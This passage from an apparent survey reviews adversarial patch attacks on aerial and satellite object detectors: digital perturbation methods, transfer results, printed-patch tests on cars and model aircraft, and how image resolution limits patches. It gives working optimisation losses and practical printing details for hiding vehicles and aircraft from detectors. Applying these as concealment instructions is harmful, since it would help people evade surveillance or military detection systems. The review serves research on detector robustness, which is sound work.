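Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, use "patch" in a different sense. Their attack changes pixel values by at most 10 levels out of 255, within selected parts of each object, and computes a new perturbation for every image. It is closer to PGD confined to small areas than to a visible pattern that an attacker could reuse. It works as follows:

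1. Divide each detected box into a grid. A box with an area above 64 by 64 pixels gets nine cells, and a medium-sized one gets four.
2. Cover one cell at a time, run the detector again and record how much the output changes.
3. Select the cells with the greatest effect, four out of nine or two out of four.
4. Adjust the pixels in these cells for ten rounds, by one level per round, in the direction that lowers the attack's loss.

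The score for a cell in step 2 is the fall in the class probability plus the loss of overlap with the original box:

(P before − P after) + (1 − IoU of the two boxes).

If covering an aircraft's tail lowers its class probability from 0.90 to 0.60 and shifts the box so that its IoU with the original is 0.80, the tail scores 0.30 for the drop in probability plus 0.20 for the shift in the box, or 0.50 in total. An earlier method, RPAttack, ranked cells by the size of their gradients, but a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and may poorly predict the effect of a larger one.

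The loss in step 4 also has two terms. One lowers the class probabilities, and the other, the "box drifting" loss, averages over all objects the highest IoU between the original box and any new one. Once no new box overlaps an object's original box, that object adds nothing to this term, and the attack can act on the remaining objects. An older loss was designed to stretch every box across the whole image. Small perturbations cannot do that, so the term kept producing large gradients that could outweigh those of the class term.

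Sun and colleagues had full access to each detector. They tested on 2,000 images from DOTA, changing about 3% of the pixels, and 2,000 from DIOR, another overhead dataset, changing about 6%. The table gives mAP across all classes. ResNet-101 is a larger version of the ResNet-50 backbone.

| Detector | DIOR, clean (%) | DIOR, attacked (%) | DOTA, clean (%) | DOTA, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
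| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 88.3 | 47.8 | 68.7 | 26.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 88.6 | 50.8 | 68.4 | 39.4 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 87.3 | 47.0 | 65.7 | 28.7 |
| FCOS, ResNet-101 | 87.6 | 51.9 | 66.8 | 32.1 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 87.3 | 39.6 | 62.2 | 17.1 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 87.3 | 44.7 | 64.8 | 20.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 89.5 | 20.3 | 69.7 | 21.7 |

YOLOv4 lost the most points on both datasets. The larger backbone kept a higher score in all six comparisons, but usually by only 3 to 5 points.

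The choice of cells and the box term both strengthened the attack, but it did not depend on either. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 kept 47.8% on DIOR under the full attack, 52.8% when the cells were chosen at random, and 55.2% without the box term. Both weakened versions still removed more than 30 points. There was no test with random noise of the same strength. Noise this faint probably does little harm, because the shuffled perturbation of Xie and colleagues barely affected their detector.

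### Twenty detectors under the same attacks

These studies cannot show which detectors are more robust in general, because each used its own attack and baseline. Mei and colleagues ran a more systematic benchmark that tested four patch attacks on 20 detectors trained on DOTA. The detectors were YOLOv2, YOLOv3, five sizes of YOLOv5, twelve other convolutional models such as SSD and Faster R-CNN, and one model with a Swin Transformer backbone.

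Mei and colleagues tested four attacks: the patch of Thys and colleagues, two versions of an adaptive patch called APPA (one with the pattern on the aircraft, the other with it outside), and CBA, which fills the background around the aircraft and leaves the aircraft uncovered. They trained the patches on aircraft images from RSOD, then tested them on the detector used for training (white-box) and on the others (transfer). As in the 2020 experiment, they used each detector's output on clean images as the reference, which set its AP on those images to 100%.

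In the digital tests, the four attacks did similar amounts of damage overall. YOLOv2 was the most vulnerable detector, even to patches made for other models. Faster R-CNN, which has two stages, and SSD, which has one, were also fairly easy to attack. The YOLOv5 models resisted the attacks well, and the Swin Transformer was the most resistant overall. YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 were least affected by ordinary noise, rain, snow and fog, followed by the Swin Transformer.

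Given these results, the 5.6% that Adhikari and colleagues reported in 2020 is probably near the worst case, because they attacked only YOLOv2. They also found that a patch beside the aircraft did little. The benchmark found the same for YOLOv2, but on the other detectors, patches outside the aircraft worked about as well as patches on it. The poor result may therefore be due more to YOLOv2 than to patch placement.

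The benchmark also lists the five most robust detectors for each attack, and the rankings differ considerably. The Swin Transformer comes first against the patch of Thys and colleagues, fourth against APPA on the aircraft and fifth against CBA, but is not listed for APPA outside the aircraft. Faster R-CNN comes first against APPA outside the aircraft and second against CBA, but is missing from the other two lists. The lists appear to come from a separate test with printed patches and model aircraft, since the order under CBA matches the confidence scores from that test, so they can't be taken as rankings of digital robustness.

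Mei and colleagues also tested 23 scene classifiers, but with perturbations across the whole image instead of patches. The results depended heavily on the attack. The white-box attack AutoAttack left even the five best classifiers with less than 0.05% accuracy. FGSM with a small budget left most of them above 50%, and did almost nothing when transferred to another model. Because the classifiers and detectors faced different types of attack, the benchmark can't be used to tell which are more fragile. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on defending aerial detectors, notes that patches that would work in a real scene are generally harder to make against detectors than against classifiers.

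Transformers did relatively well in both parts of the benchmark. Among classifiers, their advantage was clearest in transfer attacks, because perturbations made on convolutional networks did not transfer well to transformers. Against white-box PGD, however, the five best classifiers were all convolutional. Only one detector was a transformer, so its good result could come from some other feature of that model.

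Larger classifiers were generally more robust to transfer attacks but not to white-box ones. In Sun and colleagues' detectors, however, the larger backbone helped slightly even against a white-box attack.

### Transfer between datasets and detectors

An attacker may not have the images or the model that the target's owner used. Lu and colleagues tested both situations. For transfer between datasets, they trained a separate YOLOv3 on each of the three datasets and tried every patch on every model:

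| Patch trained on | AP on DOTA (%) | AP on NWPU VHR-10 (%) | AP on RSOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 93.1 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| DOTA | 44.9 | 73.6 | 78.4 |
| NWPU VHR-10 | 63.1 | 64.2 | 76.5 |
| RSOD | 59.1 | 76.2 | 71.8 |

In each column, the patch trained on that dataset worked best. Patches trained on another dataset caused a fall 50% to 77% as large, so an attacker who trains on images from a different dataset loses some of the effect, but rarely more than half.

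Patches made on YOLOv3 also lowered the AP of YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. On DOTA, YOLOv5's AP fell from 97.2% to 73.7% and Faster R-CNN's from 81.5% to 61.0%. Both falls are less than half of the 48.2 points YOLOv3 lost. On NWPU VHR-10, however, YOLOv5 lost 27.4 points, more than the 23.9 lost by YOLOv3 itself. When both the dataset and the detector changed, AP still fell by 12.7 to 24.3 points.

Lu and colleagues' results don't really support their conclusion that patches transfer better between detectors with similar designs. They based it on YOLOv5 losing 23.8 points of AP on average and Faster R-CNN only 19.0. But Faster R-CNN started from much lower scores, and both detectors lost about 25% of their clean AP.

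They also don't show how much of the transferred damage comes from the adversarial pattern. Any patch on an aircraft hides part of it from every detector. In the 2020 experiment, random-noise patches of the largest size lowered YOLOv2's score by 47 points. A fall of 15 to 27 points on a new detector could therefore come partly from covering the aircraft. Only a random-pattern control on the same detector could show how much.

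Perturbations spread across the whole image don't have this problem, because they don't cover anything. *FFA* argues that attacks based on a detector's predictions transfer weakly because they don't find weaknesses that detectors share, so it attacks the features of the foreground objects instead. The argument seems too general, since the attack of Li, Xu and colleagues uses predictions and still transferred well between rotated-box detectors. But those detectors had the same backbone, and the argument may hold better where the backbones differ.

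### Do the older figures describe current detectors?

Much of the detailed evidence comes from YOLOv2 to YOLOv5 and other detectors of that period. These YOLO versions start from anchors, preset box shapes that the network adjusts to fit an object, while the main YOLO models from YOLOv8 on predict boxes without them. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *AdvYOLO* that adversarial images made on anchor-based models often transfer poorly to the newer ones.

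An attacker can get around this by using a newer substitute model. Dai and colleagues built one for the purpose. It combines the main types of convolutional block from YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11, so that a single model supplies gradients that would otherwise require three. Their attack also uses momentum, which was the most effective technique in the classifier tests of Mei and colleagues. Instead of following only the current gradient, the attack keeps a running total:

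gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁.

Here μ sets how much of the previous total carries over, and the division puts the gradients from different rounds on the same scale. Each round then raises or lowers each pixel according to the sign of g. Suppose a pixel's gradient is positive for four rounds and negative in the fifth. If the gradients are similar in size and μ is close to 1, the attack still raises that pixel in the fifth round. This makes the perturbation depend less on quirks of the substitute model that appear in only one round.

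Dai and colleagues tested seven YOLO models, including YOLOv12, and report transfer rates of 67.53% on NWPU VHR-10 and 90.71% on HRSC2016, a ship dataset. These rates are not directly comparable with drops in AP, but they suggest that current YOLO models remain vulnerable. They also suggest that an old adversarial image may fail on a new detector because the detector is different rather than because it is robust.

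Few of the other recent studies test the newest models. *The Vanishing Truth Patch* (2026) reports a high success rate in hiding objects from YOLOv3 and two sizes of YOLOv5. *ColorFD* uses updated versions of the same two models and Faster R-CNN. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense*, attack YOLOv8 with a patch that disrupts both localization and classification. *ARMOR* focuses on YOLOv3 but also includes YOLOv11. It is therefore hard to say whether a white-box patch that halves YOLOv3's AP would do more or less damage to a 2026 detector.

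The evidence on transformers is mixed. The Swin Transformer resisted patches well in the benchmark. But AO2-DETR, the rotated-box transformer that Li, Xu and colleagues tested, lost more than half its mAP50 to perturbations made for a different detector. That attack made faint changes to pixels instead of adding a patch, so a transformer may resist one type of attack but not the other.

Open-vocabulary detectors are a bigger departure, because they look for whatever the user describes in words instead of a fixed list of categories. *Open-Text Aerial Detection* (2026) argues that fixed lists are increasingly inadequate for uses such as traffic surveillance and logistics. The patch experiments on DOTA, NWPU VHR-10 and RSOD all used fixed lists, so their results may not carry over. A patch that hides an aircraft from a search for "aeroplane" might fail when the user types "fighter jet", or it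 might work for both if it disrupts image features that both searches rely on. Researchers could test this on familiar images, since *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) notes that datasets such as DOTA and DIOR now have language annotations.

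## Do printed patterns still work when photographed from the air?

Printed patterns can lower a detector's scores on aerial photographs, but only a few experiments have used real vehicles, and their results conflict. In one, patches on or around cars lowered the detector's average scores by 25% to 80%. In another, a drone filmed a Jeep with a printed patch on its roof, and the patch had no visible effect in any frame. Several other physical tests used model aircraft.

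An attacker who prints a pattern has much less control over the image than one who edits the file. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, sun and shade change the printed colours, and the camera's height and angle determine how large the pattern looks and which way it points.

### How to prepare a patch for printing

Attackers usually simulate these changes at random while they optimise the patch, as Thys and colleagues did. This is called expectation over transformation, because it lowers the expected (average) score over many simulated conditions. A pattern that works only at one size or brightness has a poor average, so the optimisation moves away from it.

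Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, changed the patch's size at random and rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way, to allow for imprecise printing and placement. They also varied its brightness and contrast and added noise, to allow for the printer and the light. Their method is an adaptation of the one Thys and colleagues used on pedestrians. For a patch P, it minimises

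average of the highest objectness score in each image + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P).

NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. Given a list C of printable colours, it measures how far each pixel p of the patch is from the nearest colour c on the list, and adds up these distances:

NPS(P) = Σₚ min_c ‖p − c‖.

A pure green pixel has red, green and blue values of (0, 1, 0). If the nearest printable colour is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the pixel adds 0.37 to the penalty. A pixel that exactly matches a printable colour adds nothing.

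TV, or total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels:

TV(P) = Σₚ √[(p − right neighbour)² + (p − lower neighbour)²].

A pixel of 0.8 with a right neighbour of 0.5 and a lower neighbour of 0.4 adds 0.5 to the total variation penalty, while a pixel in an area of uniform colour adds nothing. The penalty therefore favours broad areas of colour over fine speckle, which a distant camera would blur into a single shade.

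Too much smoothing also weakens a patch. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the weight of the TV term for strips on the ground around a car. The strips lowered the car's objectness score by 33% on average with no smoothing, 81% with a weight of 1, 79% with a weight of 2.5, and only 47% with a weight of 40, which left the pattern almost uniform. These tests were digital, so some smoothing helps even without printing, probably because shrinking a detailed pattern to fit a small car in an image blurs fine speckle, much as a distant camera would.

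Even with simulated changes, a pasted patch may not match the scene around it. For example, it may look crisp and evenly lit in a hazy or shadowed photograph. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024) argues that this mismatch can misdirect the optimisation. Its method adjusts the patch's appearance to the surrounding image during training. The researchers tested it in computer-rendered 3-D scenes so they could control the light and other conditions.

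### Real cars from 40 and 60 metres up

Du and colleagues ran one of the first tests with printed patches and real vehicles seen from above. They photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Their detector was a YOLOv3 model fine-tuned on COWC, a dataset of cars in overhead images.

The attacker had several advantages in these tests. The attacker knew the detector's parameters and optimised each patch on photographs of the site where it would be used, 780 for the street and 500 for the car park. These photographs were taken from the same height as those in the later test, so the patch appeared at roughly the right size during training.

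Du and colleagues tried two designs. One was a roof patch of 1189 × 841 mm, the size of an A0 poster. The other was a set of three strips, each 3200 × 200 mm, that lie on the ground around three sides of the car. A driver can park between the strips without altering the car. Together the strips cover about 1.9 square metres, nearly twice the area of the roof patch. They used the strips only in the street, because the cars in the car park stood too close together.

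The digital test measured the percentage drop in each car's objectness score, averaged over all cars. In the street, the strips lowered the score by 81% and random strips by 22%, while the roof patch lowered it by 71% and a random patch by 29%. In the car park, the roof patch lowered it by 88% and a random patch by 51%.

For the physical test, they printed the patches on coated paper and filmed three cars. No frame can show a car both with and without its patch, so they divided the average score in the frames with the patch by the average in the frames without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the patch cut the average score by three quarters.

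| Site, car and patch | Parked in sun | Parked in shade | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, grey car, roof patch | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 |
| Street, white car, roof patch | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 |
| Street, grey car, ground strips | 0.429 | – | – |
| Street, white car, ground strips | 0.748 | – | – |
| Car park, grey car, roof patch | 0.509 | – | – |
| Car park, white car, roof patch | 0.746 | – | – |
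| Car park, blue car, roof patch | – | 0.208 | – |

(The paper's text gives the falls as 25% to 85%, but the lowest ratio, 0.197, is a fall of 80%.)

In the street, the printed roof patches lowered the scores by 66% to 80%, about as much as the digital ones (71%). The printed strips lowered them by only 57% and 25%, compared with 81% in the digital test. The roof patches also lost much of their effect when printed in the car park test, where the digital versions had worked best. The grey and white cars' scores fell by only 49% and 25%.

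The physical test had no printed random pattern for comparison, which makes the weaker results hard to interpret. In the digital test, random roof patches in the car park lowered the score by 51%, at least as much as the optimised prints did on the grey and white cars. The printed strips around the white car did about as well as random digital strips. These three results therefore give little evidence that the optimised pattern mattered. The street results for the roof patch are much stronger, because the scores fell more than twice as far as with a random digital patch.

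The blue car's score fell by 79%, but the car stood in the shade and already had a lower score without the patch. The test therefore can't separate the effects of the car, the light and the patch.

The ratio also isn't a detection rate. If a car scores 0.9 without a patch, a ratio of 0.25 brings its average score to about 0.23, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would usually miss the car. A ratio of 0.75 brings the average to about 0.68, so the detector would still find the car in most frames.

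Woo and Lee suggest that the strips failed when printed because they depend on their exact position relative to the car, which changes with viewing angle and small placement errors. A roof patch moves with the car and stays visible. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is based on two cars and two measurements with strips. The strips' narrow shape may also have contributed. At 20 cm across, they are less than a quarter as wide as the roof patch, so blur would damage their pattern more.

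### A repeat of the digital test

Woo and Lee repeated the digital street experiment with the same type of detector and the same patch designs, and added a version with only two strips. Their paper also includes a table of physical results, but it cites Du and colleagues and has the same 11 ratios. The frame counts in Woo and Lee's text also equal the sums of Du and colleagues' counts. The physical evidence on these patches therefore still comes from one set of recordings.

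The digital repeat is useful because it reports mAP as well as the fall in objectness. The table shows the results on images without simulated weather. "Weather-trained" means the attacker also simulated snow, rain, fog, autumn colours and changes in brightness while optimising the patch.

| Patch | mAP (%) | Fall in objectness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | – |
| Roof, random pattern | 20.0 | 29.1 |
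| Roof, optimised | 6.0 | 72.6 |
| Roof, weather-trained | 4.1 | 53.8 |
| Three strips, random pattern | 27.3 | 20.7 |
| Three strips, optimised | 7.5 | 85.5 |
| Three strips, weather-trained | 4.9 | 79.4 |
| Two strips, random pattern | 39.7 | 15.7 |
| Two strips, optimised | 10.9 | 67.4 |
| Two strips, weather-trained | 5.5 | 66.5 |

The optimised roof patch lowered mAP by 50 points, but a random one of the same size lowered it by 36, so covering part of the car explains much of the loss. Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns are the main cause of the damage. Their objectness figures support this better than their mAP figures do, because the random patch lowered objectness 40% as much as the optimised patch but lowered mAP 72% as much.

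But covering the car can't be the whole explanation. Three random strips on the ground lowered mAP by 29 points, though they should hide little or none of the car. An unfamiliar bright shape next to a car may be enough to confuse this detector.

The two measures also give opposite results for weather training. It made all three designs weaker by objectness, both on normal test images and on images with simulated weather, but stronger by mAP in all six comparisons. Woo and Lee chose objectness as their main measure and concluded that weather training doesn't help.

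The measures can disagree because the objectness measure covers only how far each real car's score falls, so false boxes elsewhere in the image don't affect it. mAP depends on how the correct boxes rank against the false ones, and on whether they fit the cars.

A patch that lowers objectness less can still reduce average precision more. Suppose an image has four cars that each score 0.9, and one patch lowers all four scores to 0.3, a 67% fall in objectness. If no false box scores above 0.3, the cars still rank first, and average precision stays at 100% as long as the evaluation counts boxes with such low scores. A second patch lowers the cars' scores only to 0.45, a 50% fall, but also produces four false boxes that score 0.6. The precision at the four correct boxes is then 1/5, 2/6, 3/7 and 4/8, and average precision drops to 37%.

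Weather-trained patches may cause more false or badly placed boxes in this way, but this is a guess, because Woo and Lee don't break the errors down by type. They say objectness falls less because fog, rain and strong changes in brightness alter both the patch and the scene, so gradients from different kinds of weather pull the pattern in different directions and make it more generic.

Du and colleagues also found that weather training made patches less effective when measured by objectness, and average precision showed the same effect in their experiment. So the choice of measure explains the conflict within the 2026 results, but not the difference between the two studies. Neither study printed a weather-trained patch, and it remains unclear whether such training would help outdoors.

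The same problem affects the choice of design. Three strips beat the roof patch on objectness in both studies. The roof patch did slightly better on mAP in Woo and Lee's test, at 6.0% against 7.5% for the strips, but the strips did better on average precision in the earlier study. Neither measure directly shows how often the detector misses a car at the threshold in use, which is what an attacker trying to hide one would want to know.

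### Why did the patches fail in the desert?

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues reached a very different result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). The team, mostly from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in California while a drone followed it, usually at 400 feet (about 120 metres). The sun was bright, the Jeep raised dust, and trees sometimes hid part of it.

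They tested four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs. The other three were trained further on satellite images (xView), aerial images of cars (COWC) or drone images of a military vehicle in the Californian desert (OATML). For each version they optimised two patterns, one 160 by 160 pixels and one 320 by 320. They then printed patches on several kinds of paper and on fabric, and put them on the Jeep or on the ground along its route. The main prints were 4 feet (1.2 metres) square.

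The digital attacks worked well on the two most accurate detectors. The table gives mAP, averaged over several IoU thresholds. The random patterns are the starting points for the optimisation.

| Patch | COWC detector | OATML detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 160 pixels, random | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 160 pixels, optimised | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 320 pixels, random | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 320 pixels, optimised | 0.00 | 0.02 |

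Hartnett and colleagues made 22 video sequences with the printed patches and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The patches did not stop the detector from finding the Jeep or cause it to draw false boxes on the patches themselves. The researchers concluded that the real-world threat "may be overstated", although they did not claim that every physical attack would fail.

The two experiments differed in many ways:

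| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main print | 1.19 × 0.84 m on the roof | 1.22 × 1.22 m on the roof or ground |
| Camera height | 40 or 60 m | Mostly about 120 m |
| Images used to optimise the patch | Photographs of the test site | Existing datasets |
| Simulated changes | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast, noise | None, except size for one patch |
| Aim of the optimisation | Lower the highest objectness score | Raise the detector's whole loss |
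| Measure of physical success | Average fall in score | Visible errors in the output |

Print size doesn't explain the failure, because the desert patch was the larger of the two. Printing doesn't seem to explain it either. When Hartnett and colleagues photographed two of the prints close up with a phone, the detector reported many false objects on them but none on a blank white wall. The desert scene alone was not the cause, because a patch pasted digitally into a desert image also worked.

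The best explanation is probably scale. Each pixel in xView's satellite images covers 30 cm of ground, so a 160-pixel patch is 48 metres wide. The print was only 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times smaller. Its size in the drone's frames also depended on the camera. If a frame 1,920 pixels wide covers 150 metres of ground, the print is about 15 pixels wide, about a tenth of the width for which the attack optimised it.

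Hartnett and colleagues tested this sensitivity digitally. The attack stopped working when they shrank either the patch or the image around it to 89.5% of its original size. They also optimised one patch with random resizing between half and twice its normal size, but saw no noticeable improvement. That range would not have covered a tenfold or fortyfold difference in size, so the result is only weak evidence against this kind of training.

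Another handicap was that the attack aimed to raise the detector's whole loss. Much of the digital damage came from false boxes, not missed vehicles. With the larger patch on OATML images, mAP fell from 0.71 to 0.02, but average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the detector still found nearly as many vehicles as before. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that even a working patch on a Jeep's roof would mark the Jeep with extra boxes. They put the patch on the roof so that they could film it against many backgrounds.

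The difference in camera height probably matters less, because the patch also failed in close-range frames that the drone filmed from lower heights. But those frames are a flawed test, because the detector had learned from satellite images and mistook the Jeep for a building.

The teams may disagree partly because they judged success differently. Hartnett and colleagues looked for obvious errors in the detector's output and did not measure changes in score. The weakest result from the car park, a 25% drop in the Jeep's score, might have looked like a complete failure in their test.

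The two results are therefore compatible. A patch optimised for one detector, site and camera height can at least sometimes hide a car from a fairly low camera, while a patch optimised on general datasets, with almost no allowance for changes in size, has no effect under harder conditions. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A useful next test would move the successful street method to the desert, raise the drone in steps, and include a printed random pattern as a control.

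Neither experiment tested satellite images, in which a print this small would cover only a few pixels.

### Tests with model aircraft

Printing a patch for an airliner and flying a drone over it is expensive, and most airports would not allow it. Researchers who target aircraft have mostly used scale models.

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, introduced AP-PA, the patch that Mei and colleagues call APPA and tested both on the aircraft and beside it. Its training loss lowers the average objectness score over all n detected objects, not just the highest score in the image:

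L_obj = (1/n) Σᵢ (objectness score of object i).

If an image shows ten parked aircraft, every round uses information from all ten. This did not always make the patch more effective. In digital white-box tests, AP-PA on the aircraft left Faster R-CNN with an AP of 32.9%, compared with 46.9% for the older patch. But it was weaker against the smallest YOLOv5 model, leaving it with an AP of 83.9%, compared with 77.2% for the older patch.

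These digital tests included a random-noise control, and the comparison supports AP-PA on most detectors. YOLOv2 had an AP of 94.2% with noise and 6.3% with the optimised patch. The paper's largest reported drop, 87.86 points, is the difference between these two scores, so it excludes the effect of covering the aircraft. The difference was much smaller for the Swin Transformer, which had an AP of 89.1% with noise and 73.6% with the optimised patch.

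The physical evidence in the same paper is more limited. Lian and colleagues first photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs into existing aerial images, after which the detector no longer found some of the aircraft. This tests the effects of printing and photographing the patches, but not the effects of light or viewing distance at a real site. They then photographed model aircraft from several angles and distances, and presented the results mainly as example images.

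In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test with printed patches, using the contextual background attack, which leaves the aircraft uncovered. To make a pattern, they photographed a model aircraft against a black backdrop, separated it from the background, and optimised only the background pixels. During training they placed this picture next to real aircraft in aerial images. The loss included both the aircraft inside the pattern and the one beside it, so the pattern had to hide both.

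They tested the printed patterns on 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale and recorded each detector's average confidence in detecting the aircraft. Any confidence below 0.2 counted as zero. The table shows results for six of the detectors, each tested with patterns optimised on that detector.

| Detector | Patch of Thys and colleagues | AP-PA on the aircraft | AP-PA beside it | CBA around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
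| YOLOv2 | 0.096 | 0.038 | 0.771 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.805 | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| SSD | 0.179 | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.752 | 0.503 | 0.968 | 0.264 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.982 | 0.867 | 0.889 | 0.022 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.497 | 0.701 | 0.847 | 0.438 |

As with the strips around cars, the patch beside the aircraft lost most of its effect in print. In the digital tests, it reduced AP to 30.3% for Faster R-CNN and 44.6% for SSD. With the printed patch beside model aircraft, both detectors' average confidence was still above 90%, though confidence and AP are different measures.

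The CBA results show that a printed pattern can work without covering its target. This may be because the pattern surrounds the aircraft completely and touches its outline. But size and position don't seem to be enough. When Lian and colleagues put AP-PA patterns in the same place at the same size, the detector's predictions barely changed. Those AP-PA patterns are the closest thing to a control pattern in the physical tests.

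CBA patterns also transferred well between detectors, except for the one optimised on YOLOv2, which transferred poorly. A pattern optimised on the smallest YOLOv5 model reduced the average confidence of seven other detectors to zero, including VarifocalNet. The pattern optimised on VarifocalNet itself left that detector's average confidence at 0.438, so white-box access does not guarantee a stronger patch if the optimisation goes badly.

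The smoothness penalty mattered for printed patterns as well as digital ones. Lian and colleagues tried five weights from 0 to 150 on SSD and settled on 1.5. With smaller weights, the pattern lost too much of its effect when printed and photographed, while larger weights made it too simple.

Scale models reproduce only some of the difficulties of aerial photography. A 1:400 model photographed from one metre above appears the same size as a real aircraft photographed from 400 metres. The changes in angle and light are also real, and CBA kept working at the four angles and six brightness levels in the paper's examples. But a metre of air adds almost no haze. The model's pattern also fits on one sheet from a desktop printer, while a full-size version for an airliner 60 metres long and wide would be about 60 metres square, or 3,600 times the area of the roof patch in the car experiment.

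In *Physical Adversarial Background Patch Against Aerial Object Detection Based on Pareto Efficiency*, Li, Li, Gong and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the area by looking for background patches that balance effectiveness against size. A patch is Pareto-efficient if no other patch is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Suppose one patch hides 90% of aircraft and covers 100 square metres, a second hides 80% and covers 60, and a third hides 70% and covers 80. The third is not efficient, because the second is smaller and hides more. The choice between the first two depends on how much area the attacker can cover. Woo and Lee cite this work as a physical attack but don't mention whether it used real vehicles or scale models, so it can't settle the disagreement between the car and desert tests.

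A large printed background is also easy to notice. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection*, consider this a critical weakness of most physical attacks and try to make the background less conspicuous to people. *Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025) instead covers the whole target vehicle with the pattern. It simulates the physical conditions and trains the camouflage at several scales, because a vehicle appears at different sizes during a drone's flight.

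## Which properties of overhead images help or hinder an attack?

Ground sampling distance probably matters more than any other image property when an attack uses a printed pattern. A patch that fills hundreds of pixels in a low drone photograph fills about a dozen in a sharp satellite image, and most of its pattern disappears. Other properties help the attacker, including the steady view from above. Few experiments have changed one property at a time, so much of the evidence is indirect.

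### How many pixels does a patch get?

The roof patch that Du and colleagues tested on real cars measured 1.189 × 0.841 metres, and their ground strips measured 3.2 × 0.2 metres. Dividing these lengths by the ground sampling distance gives the size in pixels. The table also includes a car of 4.5 × 1.8 metres for comparison.

| Ground covered by one pixel | Roof patch (pixels) | Ground strip (pixels) | Car (pixels) |
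|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 24 × 17 | 64 × 4 | 90 × 36 |
| 30 cm | 4 × 3 | 11 × 0.7 | 15 × 6 |
| 50 cm | 2 × 2 | 6 × 0.4 | 9 × 4 |

Each pixel records roughly the average light from its square of ground. Suppose a patch is a checkerboard of 10 cm squares, black (0) and white (255). A 30 cm pixel lined up with the pattern covers nine squares, four or five of them white, so its value is 113 or 142. The contrast falls from 255 levels to less than 30. At 50 cm, each pixel covers 25 squares and the contrast is about 10.

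The ground strips do even worse, because a 20 cm strip can't fill a 30 cm pixel. If the strip has a brightness of 200 and the asphalt 80, a pixel that contains the strip's full width records 160. If the strip lies half in one pixel and half in the next, both record 120. A small shift of the camera therefore changes the colours that reach the detector.

Coarse patterns are less affected when neighbouring colours mix. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, describe the same mixing when a patch shrinks with distance or software resizes it. Their method groups the patch's pixels into larger blocks of one colour while optimising it. These patches worked better both digitally and physically, though the target was a detector of pedestrians at ground level. In the aircraft experiment of Lu and colleagues, even a pattern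 of 10 by 10 cells removed about a third of the detector's AP on DOTA. A roof patch at 30 cm per pixel has room for about 12 cells.

Drone results don't show whether a patch could hide a car from a satellite. At coarser resolutions the car and the patch shrink together, so the patch still covers about 12% of the car, and the detector has less detail from which to recognise the car. At 50 cm per pixel, a plain dark sheet might impair detection as much as an optimised pattern, but that would be ordinary concealment rather than an adversarial attack.

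Patches made of large, strongly coloured blocks may also be easier to notice. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested 24 patches meant to disguise buses, cars, trucks and vans, and found that the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles. An attacker could also change the vehicle's shape. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that practical limits on texture weakened attacks, but that adding shape changes made them about as strong as attacks with unrestricted texture.

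Resolution is much less of a problem for an attacker with a larger target. An airliner 60 metres long spans 200 pixels at 30 cm per pixel, and the aircraft in the DIOR images that *ColorFD* uses range from about 30 × 30 to 300 × 300 pixels. A square patch with sides 20% of the airliner's length would measure 12 metres, or 40 pixels, on each side. It would also cover 144 square metres, so the main difficulty would be getting enough material and access to the aircraft. A large ship has a similar amount of space, though cargo and equipment may cover much of the deck. Buildings may be the easiest targets because they don't move and a flat roof of 12 by 8.5 metres spans 24 by 17 pixels at 50 cm per pixel, the same as the car patch at 5 cm.

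Czaja and colleagues made the only direct measurement on satellite images when they attacked a scene classifier with digital patches. Patches that altered more pixels succeeded more often. But the patches with few pixels were mostly on large sites, so the type of site may explain part of the trend.

### Small objects, their surroundings and crowded scenes

In an image at 30 cm per pixel, a car covers about 90 pixels. The finest grid in YOLOv3 has cells 8 pixels wide, so the car fits into about two of them. The network's features also depend on the area around each cell, and for an object this small, much of that area is road, parking lines and neighbouring cars. An attacker may be able to influence the detector by changing these surroundings.

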